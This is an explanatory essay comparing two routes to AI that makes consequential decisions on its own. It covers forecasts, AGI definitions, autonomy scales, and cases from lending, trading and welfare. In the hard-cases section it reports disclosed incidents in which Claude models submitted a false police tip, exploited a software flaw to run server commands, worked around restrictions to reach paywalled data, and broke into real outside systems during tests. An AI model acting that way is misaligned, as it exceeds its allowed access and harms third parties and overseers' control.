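# Narrow capabilities or general intelligence: two routes to autonomous decision-making AI, and the forecasts for each

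## Two routes to AI that makes decisions on its own

An artificial intelligence (AI) system makes decisions autonomously when it chooses an action and carries it out without a person approving the choice first. Software has long done this in small matters, such as filtering spam. Researchers and forecasters disagree about whether a system must become generally intelligent before it takes over consequential decisions, or whether a combination of narrower abilities could be enough.

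On the accumulation route, specialised or uneven abilities build up until together they are enough for machines to take over consequential decisions, before any system has general intelligence. On the general-intelligence route, this happens only once a single system matches people across virtually all cognitive work, which is roughly what most people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), though definitions vary considerably. If accumulation is enough, the timing depends on when the last necessary ability is developed and someone combines it with the others. If general intelligence is required, the timing depends on when the weakest abilities of the best single system reach human level.

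### A loan application on each route

On the accumulation route, a lender could handle an application for a $7,000 personal loan with several separate programs. One checks that the applicant's pay records are genuine, another estimates the probability *p* that the applicant will default, and a few lines of ordinary code compare the expected gain with the expected loss. Suppose the lender earns 15% of the loan if the borrower repays and loses 60% of it if the borrower defaults. Lending is then profitable on average when 0.15 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 0.60 × *p*, or when *p* is below 0.20. The code approves every applicant below that threshold and sends the money, even though none of these programs could do any other job.

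On the general-intelligence route, the lender keeps a human loan officer until one system can do everything the officer does. That includes asking why payments stopped for three months, making sense of income the form has no box for, and noticing when a whole batch of applications looks wrong. The rationale is that unusual cases require judgement, and that no collection of specialised parts will cover them.

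The accumulation route is already in commercial use for small consumer loans. Upstart (2025), an American company whose models serve more than 100 banks and credit unions, reported 428,056 loans for the third quarter of 2025, averaging about $6,700 each. It counted 91% of them, or some 390,000, as fully automated, meaning that the company required no human involvement from the first rate request to funding (or to signing, for car loans). The share was also 91% a year earlier, on fewer than half as many loans, and Upstart (2026) still put it above 90% in August 2026. This figure excludes the roughly four in five rate inquiries that did not lead to a loan, and it does not account for any work by staff at the lending banks.

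Business loan requests still reach bankers, but AI tools now score the borrower and draft the loan memo first, often at banks that have not updated their own rules to match, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). This is consistent with both routes. Someone who believes in accumulation will expect the line between the $7,000 loan and the business loan to keep shifting as tools improve, while someone who doesn't will expect it to stay where cases stop resembling each other.

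### Where the distinction came from

The contrast goes back to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), which surveyed AI researchers about when "transformative AI" would arrive. The paper defined this as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing humans for half or more of economically useful work. Earlier surveys had mostly asked about machines with human-level intelligence. Because a society could reach the 50% mark without any such machine, the paper distinguished narrow systems, which people create for a unique task or class of tasks, from broadly capable systems, in which a single algorithm can do a wide variety of tasks. It tied the narrow version to Eric Drexler's "comprehensive AI services", the idea that advanced AI will be a large and growing stock of separate services rather than one all-purpose mind.

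The questionnaire avoided the terms "transformative AI" and "AGI". For the narrow scenarios, it asked when AI systems could *collectively* do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are paid for, at least as well as a typical human. For the broad scenarios, it asked when a single system could do 90% or 99% of them. It did not ask about 50% for a single system because Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not envision a broadly capable system that could do only half of human tasks.

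That assumption has aged badly. The leading systems of 2026 are close to the very thing the survey left out: single models that people use for almost everything and that are good at part of it. (Whether the part comes to half of paid human tasks is a separate and much harder question.)

In a follow-up paper, *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) pointed out that even a "narrow" AI technology can be what economists call a general purpose technology. Such a technology spreads through much of the economy, as electricity did, so a system that is narrow in what it does can still have very wide effects. They also noted that forecasters had mostly tried to predict human-level machine intelligence, and had made little effort to forecast futures like Drexler's or estimate how likely they were. The published dates therefore lean towards the general intelligence route,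 and the shortage of forecasts for the accumulation route is not a sign that it is less likely.

### How the leading systems work

The way developers build general-purpose models helps explain why the old contrast stopped working. A general-purpose model is a single trained model that people use for many kinds of task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the development process in stages.

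The longest stage of training is pre-training. The model is a neural network, a large set of simple units joined by connections with adjustable strengths, or weights. For a language model, the training program feeds in a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The program then adjusts the weights slightly so that the fragment that came next gets a higher probability. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a model that gave the right word 25% scores 1.39, and one that gave it 50% scores 0.69. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They don't pick the skills one at a time. Whatever helps to predict the text (grammar, some law, some chemistry) tends to end up in the weights, which is why models gained a broad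 range of skills so early but were unreliable at them.

Post-training makes this base model useful. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, and they use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The rewards can be based on people's preferences or, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on automated checks. In the latter case, the model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a program tests each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make whatever led to the passing attempts more likely. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps before answering, and these "reasoning systems" have improved most in mathematics, coding and science.

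This kind of training works only when the results can be checked. A software test can run in seconds, but a bank may need years to learn whether a loan was good, and it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. This is probably one reason AI abilities have grown so unevenly, though surely not the only one.

A model by itself only produces output. To make an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps, developers wrap the model in extra software called scaffolding, which gives it tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer to operate. The scaffolding runs a loop:

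1. It passes the model the goal and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model proposes an action, for instance opening a file or sending a query.
3. The scaffolding carries out the action and adds the result to the record.
4. The loop starts again, and goes on until the model declares the job finished or some limit stops it.

The loop can run without a person, although a designer can include one at any step. Lenders already use such agents. PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026) reports that these agents are moving deeper into the mortgage process, where they help cut application times and handle routine servicing.

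The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the resulting systems' abilities as "jagged": the same system excels on difficult tests and fails at some basic tasks. Such systems are neither narrow nor broadly capable in the 2019 sense. Their weaknesses also change over time. In February 2026 the report listed multi-day projects among the tasks that most experts agreed these systems could not carry out independently. By November METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. These gains do not show that the unevenness will disappear. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, allow that AI may remain exceptional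 in some domains and poor in others rather than become generally competent.

The meanings of "narrow" and "general" have also shifted. The safety report classifies AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt such models to a variety of tasks, although many people would call it a textbook narrow system. Meanwhile, Google and OpenAI have built reasoning systems specialised for mathematics.

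The accumulation route now comes in more than one form. A company might chain together many narrow systems, as in the loan example. It might instead use one general-purpose model whose uneven abilities have become good enough where they matter, and cover the gaps with ordinary software or specialist models. On the general-intelligence route, neither approach is enough, and the gaps have to close first. The two camps can agree about what today's systems are and still disagree about whether a given set of abilities is enough for consequential decisions.

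### Capability, deployment and social effect

Some forecasts that seem to disagree about dates are about different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events that forecasters often treat as one. A capability exists as soon as one system has it, probably inside the company that developed it. Deployment comes when people build the capability into widely used products or workflows. Social transformation begins when the capability measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right.

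It is unclear how long the gaps will last. When American factories electrified, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, and cloud software does not require rewiring a factory. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own deployment. However, the ChatGPT figure only measures use, and a person who asks a chatbot for advice has not given it authority, the power to make its choices take effect.

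Financial firms can use AI widely while giving it little authority to make decisions. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 55% of surveyed firms' AI uses involved some degree of automated decision-making. About a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, with people overseeing critical or ambiguous decisions. Only 2% of all uses had fully autonomous decision-making. The survey is two years old, and it counted uses rather than decisions, so a lender's automatic approval of hundreds of thousands of loans might count as one use. Still, technical limits alone are unlikely to explain the 2% figure, since Upstart was automating nine loans in ten that same year.

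A demonstration that a set of narrow programs could run a bank's lending is evidence about their capability, but the bank would decide separately whether and when to let them do it. A system with general intelligence would need the bank's permission too.

### How to read a forecast

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked each respondent how many years it would take for a scenario to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having come true. For AI systems that could collectively do half of paid human tasks, the median answers in 2018 were 5, 10 and 28.5 years, or roughly 2023, 2028 and 2047.

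The first of these dates is the 10th percentile: a one-in-ten chance that the event happens by then. The 50% date is the median, with the event as likely to come before it as after. The 90th percentile leaves a one-in-ten chance of something later still, or of never. Here the median sits 5 years after the early date and more than 18 years before the late one, and this lopsided shape is common, because a project can run late by far more than it can run early. Anyone who quotes only "2028" throws most of that away. ("Median" does double duty in surveys, since it can also mean the middle respondent. The 2028 here is the middle respondent's 50% date.)

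Forecasts also change as time passes without the event. Someone who held these numbers and saw 2023 pass without it would have to drop the 10% they had assigned to the early years. The chance of the event by 2028 would then fall from 50% to (0.50 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10), or about 44%, even with no other new evidence.

Other forecasts extrapolate from a measured trend and depend on its doubling time, the period in which a quantity doubles. After *t* months with a doubling time of *T* months, the quantity has grown by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*T*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can accomplish doubles about every seven months, or grows by a factor of 3.3 a year. METR's estimate of November 2026, for the length of task that models complete with a 50% success rate, is a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or a factor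 of 10 a year. Reaching 16 times the present level takes four doublings, which would take 28 months at the slower rate and a little over 14 at the faster. Small differences in doubling time therefore change the forecast date a lot, and the calculation assumes that the trend continues until the goal is reached.

Extending a trend line sometimes predicts AI progress correctly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the 1995 first edition of their AI textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass the best human player in 1997. Russell and Norvig had a narrow target and a rating scale that everyone accepted. No such scale existed for general intelligence in 2020, and researchers still dispute the ones proposed since.

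## What makes an AI system an autonomous decision-maker

The two routes are rival accounts of how machines come to take over consequential decisions, so comparing them requires a definition of such decisions that favours neither. The word "agent" doesn't provide one, because it has no standard meaning, as *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found. OpenAI stresses that an agent completes tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own steps and tools. A definition based on what happens to a decision is easier to write than one based on the kind of machine that makes it.

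A system is a consequential autonomous decision-maker if it meets three conditions:

- Choice: it selects among two or more options, and the selection depends on the case.
- No prior approval: the selection takes effect before any person has approved it.
- Stakes: the effect is large or hard to reverse.

None of these criteria refers to intelligence, because a definition that required understanding would settle the question in favor of the general-intelligence route before anyone had examined a case.

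The choice condition is easy to meet. The lender's rule of approving every applicant whose chance of default is below 20% meets it, because the lender only set a policy and the program determined whether this applicant got $7,000. The objection that the lender made the decision when it wrote the rule has some merit, but it weakens as systems learn from data, because then nobody has written the rule.

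Neither reviewing a decision afterwards nor having an unused stop button counts as prior approval. An officer who clicks "approve" on hundreds of files a day is harder to classify. A sensible test is whether the officer has enough time and information to refuse, because otherwise the approval is a formality and the system is making the decision.

The stakes depend on how many decisions a system makes as well as on the size of each one. A $6,700 loan is a small matter to a lender, but Upstart automated 390,000 loans in one quarter. If those loans averaged $6,700, they came to about $2.6 billion, and an error in the model would affect all of them.

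### Ability, autonomy and authority

An AI system's ability is what it can do, its autonomy is how far it acts without approval, and its authority is the power that people or institutions have given it. Any of these can be high while the others are low, but published definitions often conflate them.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that people generally define autonomy either as the absence of human oversight or as the ability to act in and adapt to a complex environment. Here, autonomy means only the absence of human oversight. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) combines the two definitions in one scale, which runs from a system that can do a single automated task to one that does all tasks without oversight or control. This scale has no obvious place for a program that does one task without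 human oversight, although much of the world's consequential software is of this kind.

Separating task performance from autonomy also matters for forecasts. Sarma and colleagues define AGI by measurable task performance, not by the autonomous pursuit of goals, so a system could meet their definition without ever deciding anything.

### Two scales of autonomy

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes one of the best-known scales of autonomy. Its six levels describe how a person and an AI system share the work, and the paper estimates the ability that would probably "unlock" each one. It grades ability by comparing systems with people. "Emerging" means roughly the level of an unskilled person, while "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" mean at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled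 adults. The paper uses "AGI" much more loosely than usual, for any system with a grade across a wide range of non-physical tasks, so the ChatGPT of 2023 was already an "Emerging AGI".

| Level | How the work is shared | Example | Ability likely to unlock it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1. Tool | The person controls the task and automates minor parts | Grammar checker | Competent narrow AI |
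| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3. Collaborator | The two coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training against a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does sub-tasks | Scientific discovery, such as protein folding | Expert AGI |
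| 5. Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Personal assistants | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people may still choose a lower one. Morris and colleagues give the example of a driving examiner, who may want a car with no automation long after cars can drive themselves.

The bottom row of the table lists no narrow system, so it seems to describe the general-intelligence route. But Morris and colleagues mean more by full autonomy than acting without approval. They also assume that the system does what people intend without continuous oversight and consults them when it should. The row therefore describes full autonomy that works well. Even so, the lack of narrow systems fits badly with their remark that a car able to drive itself anywhere would probably count as narrow AI, because such a car changes lanes without anyone's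 approval, sometimes when lives are at stake.

The second scale is based on the user's role. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision that a developer can make separately from the agent's ability. To show this, they vary only the user's role and keep the model, its tools, the computer and the request the same. The request is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release.

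1. As an operator, the user plans and drives the work. The agent suggests search queries when the user opens a browser, and summarises a report on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user edits a plan that the agent has drafted, and the two divide the tasks. The user might keep the data analysis and leave the reading to the agent, and can take over any part at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice while the agent plans and does the work. The agent asks which literature to explore further. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take control.
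4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential step, such as one the user has listed in advance. It picks its own datasets.
5. As an observer, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control. The agent goes from request to finished report alone.

Decisions start to take effect without approval well before the observer level. At the approver level, the system carries out any action that is not on the list of those requiring approval. The contents of that list therefore matter more than the number of the level, and Feng and colleagues concede that it may be hard to determine reliably which actions are consequential.

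Their proposed test partly undoes the separation of autonomy from ability. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, and so on until it reaches that rate. This finds the least human involvement the agent *needs*, which depends mostly on its ability, rather than how much its owner *requires*. Stein, Cihon and colleagues come closer to measuring what the owner requires in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*. They read the code that runs an agent and score it for impact and oversight, which roughly match the stakes and approval conditions.

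### What people let agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measures how people use the company's models as agents. It draws on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions, and on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by software that customers had built on Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a program or sending a message. Because of privacy limits, the researchers could not read the records themselves, so they had Claude classify them.

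In Claude Code, the agent worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. The longest stretches of work (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Because they didn't jump when new models came out, Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. That is plausible, but the measure is rough because faster models shorten a stretch and more ambitious users lengthen it. The longest stretches also shortened somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

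As users gained experience, they moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Under the approval condition, this shift makes the agent more autonomous even if the supervision is no worse.

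Among the sampled tool calls, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so at least 27% of the calls probably had nobody involved. Anthropic does not report how many calls were both unsupervised and irreversible. If the two were independent, about 0.2% of the calls (0.27 × 0.008) would be both, or some 2,200 in the sample. The true share could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.8%.

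These are small shares of a large volume, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can test the result before it matters. The sample covers only one company's models up to early 2026 and cannot distinguish real actions from tests. It may also miss later checks of the output by a customer's staff.

### Hard cases

Knight Capital, an American stock-trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on the morning of August 1, 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (US Securities and Exchange Commission, 2013) traced the loss to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician had copied new code to only seven of the eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders activated a disused function that kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when a customer's order had been filled.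 The program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second.

No person could have approved those trades one by one, and Knight had authorised the program to trade so that nobody would have to. The case easily meets the approval and stakes conditions. It barely meets the choice condition, because although the program selected where and when to send each order, no one would call this judgement.

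Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used even simpler arithmetic. A program compared the fortnightly income that welfare recipients had reported with yearly totals from the tax office. If a recipient did not supply other evidence, it spread the yearly total evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half, would have a yearly total of A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The program would find A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights in which the person had earned nothing, and raise a debt.

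The Federal Court of Australia (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, put the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.763 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. Officials chose the averaging rule, so they are responsible, but the program produced the individual findings that staff had previously checked by hand. The government later refunded what it had collected, but the decisions were not easy to reverse, since the refunds took years and a court case.

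MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system, is by contrast capable but not autonomous. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026), the system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. Because the cases were simulated, the system made no decisions about a real patient's care. If a hospital connected it to its ordering software and dropped the requirement for a doctor's signature, the system would meet all three conditions, even though its capabilities had not changed.

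OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026), in the magazine Fortune, reports that they can browse, send email and make purchases on their own initiative through any accounts the user connects. Morris and colleagues listed this kind of personal assistant as not yet unlocked, and the launch doesn't prove that Dots work as well as they had in mind. Dots act on the user's authority, and a shop may be unable to tell whether an order came from the user or the agent. The stakes are low for most purchases, but they can rise depending on which accounts the user connects, and no institution has to approve those connections.

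A system can also produce effects that nobody authorised. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed several cases. In one, Anthropic had instructed a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming that it might have information. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and that the police learned of it only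 when Anthropic told them in October.

Here the model made a choice that nobody approved, but the stakes condition fails because nothing came of the tip. It could have been met, since a false lead in a murder case can waste investigators' time or bring suspicion on someone. The model had no authority in the ordinary sense, but it needed only access, and the form was open to anyone on the internet. In other cases in the same disclosure, Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all these cases minimal and rated them well below the intrusions in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), where Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests that Anthropic had wrongly believed were offline. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal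 tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company responded by removing access, which is easier than changing what a model tends to do.

### What is already true and what is in dispute

The table places these cases by breadth of ability and by the authority that people had given each system.

| Breadth of ability | No authority | Authority within one user's accounts | Authority to act on many people or large sums |
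|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed procedure | | | Knight Capital's trading program; Robodebt |
| One field | MAI-DxO in simulated cases | | Upstart's lending models |
| Many kinds of task | Claude Haiku 4.5 on the police website, which acted anyway | Dots | |

Across these cases, authority tends to decrease as ability increases. The systems with the most authority are the narrowest, probably because a bank or a government department can specify a narrow job in advance and expects to know what it is getting. That expectation is often wrong, as Knight found.

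Systems without general intelligence already make consequential decisions on their own, and they did so years before ChatGPT. A weak form of the accumulation claim is therefore true. Anyone who holds that autonomous decision-making requires AGI must define it more strictly than the three conditions do.

People who claim that AI can make decisions autonomously without general intelligence usually mean that it can make difficult decisions competently. In its strong form, the claim covers open-ended, high-stakes decisions. A decision is open-ended when nobody has listed the options or the relevant facts beforehand, so the decision-maker must also work out what the question is. Competently means at least as well as the professionals who now make such decisions, including in the rare cases that cause most of the damage.

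Nothing in the table settles the strong form. If anything, Knight and Robodebt count against it, since both programs failed in circumstances that their designers had not planned for and that an attentive clerk might have noticed. Upstart's models may well be competent, but a loan application is a closed question. MAI-DxO is the most favourable case, because it had to choose which questions to ask and which tests to order, and it did so better than the physicians. However, it worked on cases that someone had already written up and that had a known correct answer, whereas a doctor on a ward also has to notice which patients need attention.

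## What counts as general intelligence

Anyone who argues that machines can make open-ended, high-stakes decisions competently without general intelligence has to define general intelligence. Forecasters use the term to mean very different things. Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that it has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit the business interests or ideology of the people who use it. That is a fair criticism of the term, but several of the definitions are precise enough to compare.

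### The main definitions

Under OpenAI's charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because of the word "most", a system could fail at 40% of paid work and still qualify. The charter also requires autonomy, which most other definitions leave out, and it does not exclude physical work.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the term used in the largest surveys of AI researchers, is much stricter. Machines reach it when they can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so a single difficult task can delay it. Full automation of labour, from the same surveys, applies this standard to whole occupations. Sarma and colleagues treat it as also requiring economic deployment, although the survey question is only about feasibility. Researchers' median dates for HLMI and full automation of labour were 69 years apart, even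 though the two sound nearly equivalent.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the term top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) for AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition leaves out physical work and cost, but it sets a higher standard by comparing AI with top experts. Morris and colleagues use their grades, from "Emerging" upwards, instead of a single threshold, and a system can be far better at some tasks than its grade suggests.

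*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". The paper rejects economic tests, such as the $100 billion in profit that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, because a narrow technology like the iPhone can also earn billions.

The definitions use different human benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with one person, while the HLMI benchmark is the workers in every job at once, a standard no human could meet. The definitions also differ on whether a single system has to do everything. HLMI refers to "machines" and the charter to "systems", so a large enough collection of specialised services could satisfy either. A forecast for HLMI is therefore not strictly a forecast for the general-intelligence route, although people often cite it as one.

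### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues turn their definition into a score using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built over a century by analysing which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. They adapt ten of the theory's broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and leave out physical ones such as touch and movement.

| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
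|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list just heard | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
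| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Finding a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, reacting and comparing quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability's score is the sum of smaller scores. In reasoning, GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction (2 points), working out what other people know or believe (2) and planning (1). It earned 2 of 4 points for induction and 0 of 1 for adaptation, which requires inferring an unstated rule from feedback. Its reasoning score was therefore 7 out of 10, and adding its scores for the other nine abilities gives a total of 57. Two graders can reach different totals because there is no fixed set of questions.

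The total doesn't show that GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, for visual reasoning, and on seven of the ten speed tests. Its 4 points for retrieval were all for fluency, and it scored 0 of 4 for avoiding invented facts. The three memory abilities account for 22 of the 43 points it missed.

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90% overall but zero on memory storage, which would be a form of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights for the same reason and doubts that a system that cannot retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent.

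The problem comes from adding the scores, which lets a strength in one ability make up for a weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a measure that depends on how balanced the scores are. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores (as fractions), illustrates the difference. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because one of its ten scores is zero. If it gained a single point for memory storage, its total would rise from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean would jump from 0% to about 49%. Neither increase is a good measure of the improvement, which is another reason to prefer the profile.

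Nobody seems to have published a full score for a 2026 model. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), published in November, still uses the 2025 table. Newer models have clearly improved, but how much depends on how a grader treats memory. OpenAI has given GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, an experimental feature in its programming tool that keeps notes and lets the model search earlier parts of its work. Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of workaround a "capability contortion" because it uses one strength to cover for a missing ability. A grader who didn't count such notes could give a model at most 90%, even if it were perfect at everything else.

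Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, expect ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps. For instance, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they received the puzzles as text, so their weakness was probably in seeing rather than reasoning. They think memory storage needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. Such a model would need more than half the points for memory storage.

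Much of the dispute between the two routes is over whether the notes should count. On the accumulation route, a database or a search tool is a legitimate component, even if the model could not manage without it. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that such workarounds are inefficient and do not scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. That is a claim about performance, so experiments can settle it without agreement on what intelligence means.

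*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that this definition also leaves out autonomous agency and does not specify whether performing well on request is enough.

### Jaggedness

The term "jagged" for such uneven profiles comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 realistic tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster than those without it, and graders rated their work more highly. On another task, which the researchers had chosen because it was beyond the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. The two kinds of task looked about equally hard to a person. The main feature of jaggedness is that a task's difficulty for people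 is a poor guide to whether the model will fail at it.

Jaggedness is easy to find in 2026. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that the economist Basil Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move some old iTunes playlists to Spotify. The model succeeded, but Halperin had to supervise it for three hours.

The ARC-AGI tests are a more systematic example. The ARC Prize foundation designs them to measure what people can do and AI cannot. ARC-AGI-3, the third version, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. On the ARC Prize leaderboard in November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the first version and 81.7% on the second, but only 2.6% on the third.

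Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, argued in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025) that the unevenness of AI capabilities may persist, partly because much important work has no quick check to train against. The speed at which particular weaknesses shrink is evidence against her view. GPT-5.6 scored under 8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored at least 62.7% two months later. But ARC-AGI-3 is a game with a definite outcome, the kind of task on which Toner would expect fast progress, so the gain is only weak evidence that AI will improve as quickly at work that is hard to check.

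### The disputes of 2026

In January 2026 the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra disputed a claim that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 already met OpenAI's definition. Cotra wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that the model could not do some useful cognitive jobs, such as running a vending machine at a profit. But Cotra did not find the debate very interesting, because people can read phrases like "virtually all cognitive tasks" in very different ways.

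Cotra proposed forecasting a "completely self-sufficient AI population" instead. This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants and robots they depend on, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Cotra thought this milestone more likely than not within ten years, and expected many people who say AGI is already here to find that absurd. The milestone is useful because it exposes such disagreements. It is also neutral between the two routes, because a population of specialised systems could meet it. However, it would be a very late warning for anyone worried about consequential decisions, which people could hand over to AI long before it becomes self-sufficient.

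The argument resumed when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally believed that the company had reached AGI but left users to decide, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, replied within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as objecting that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

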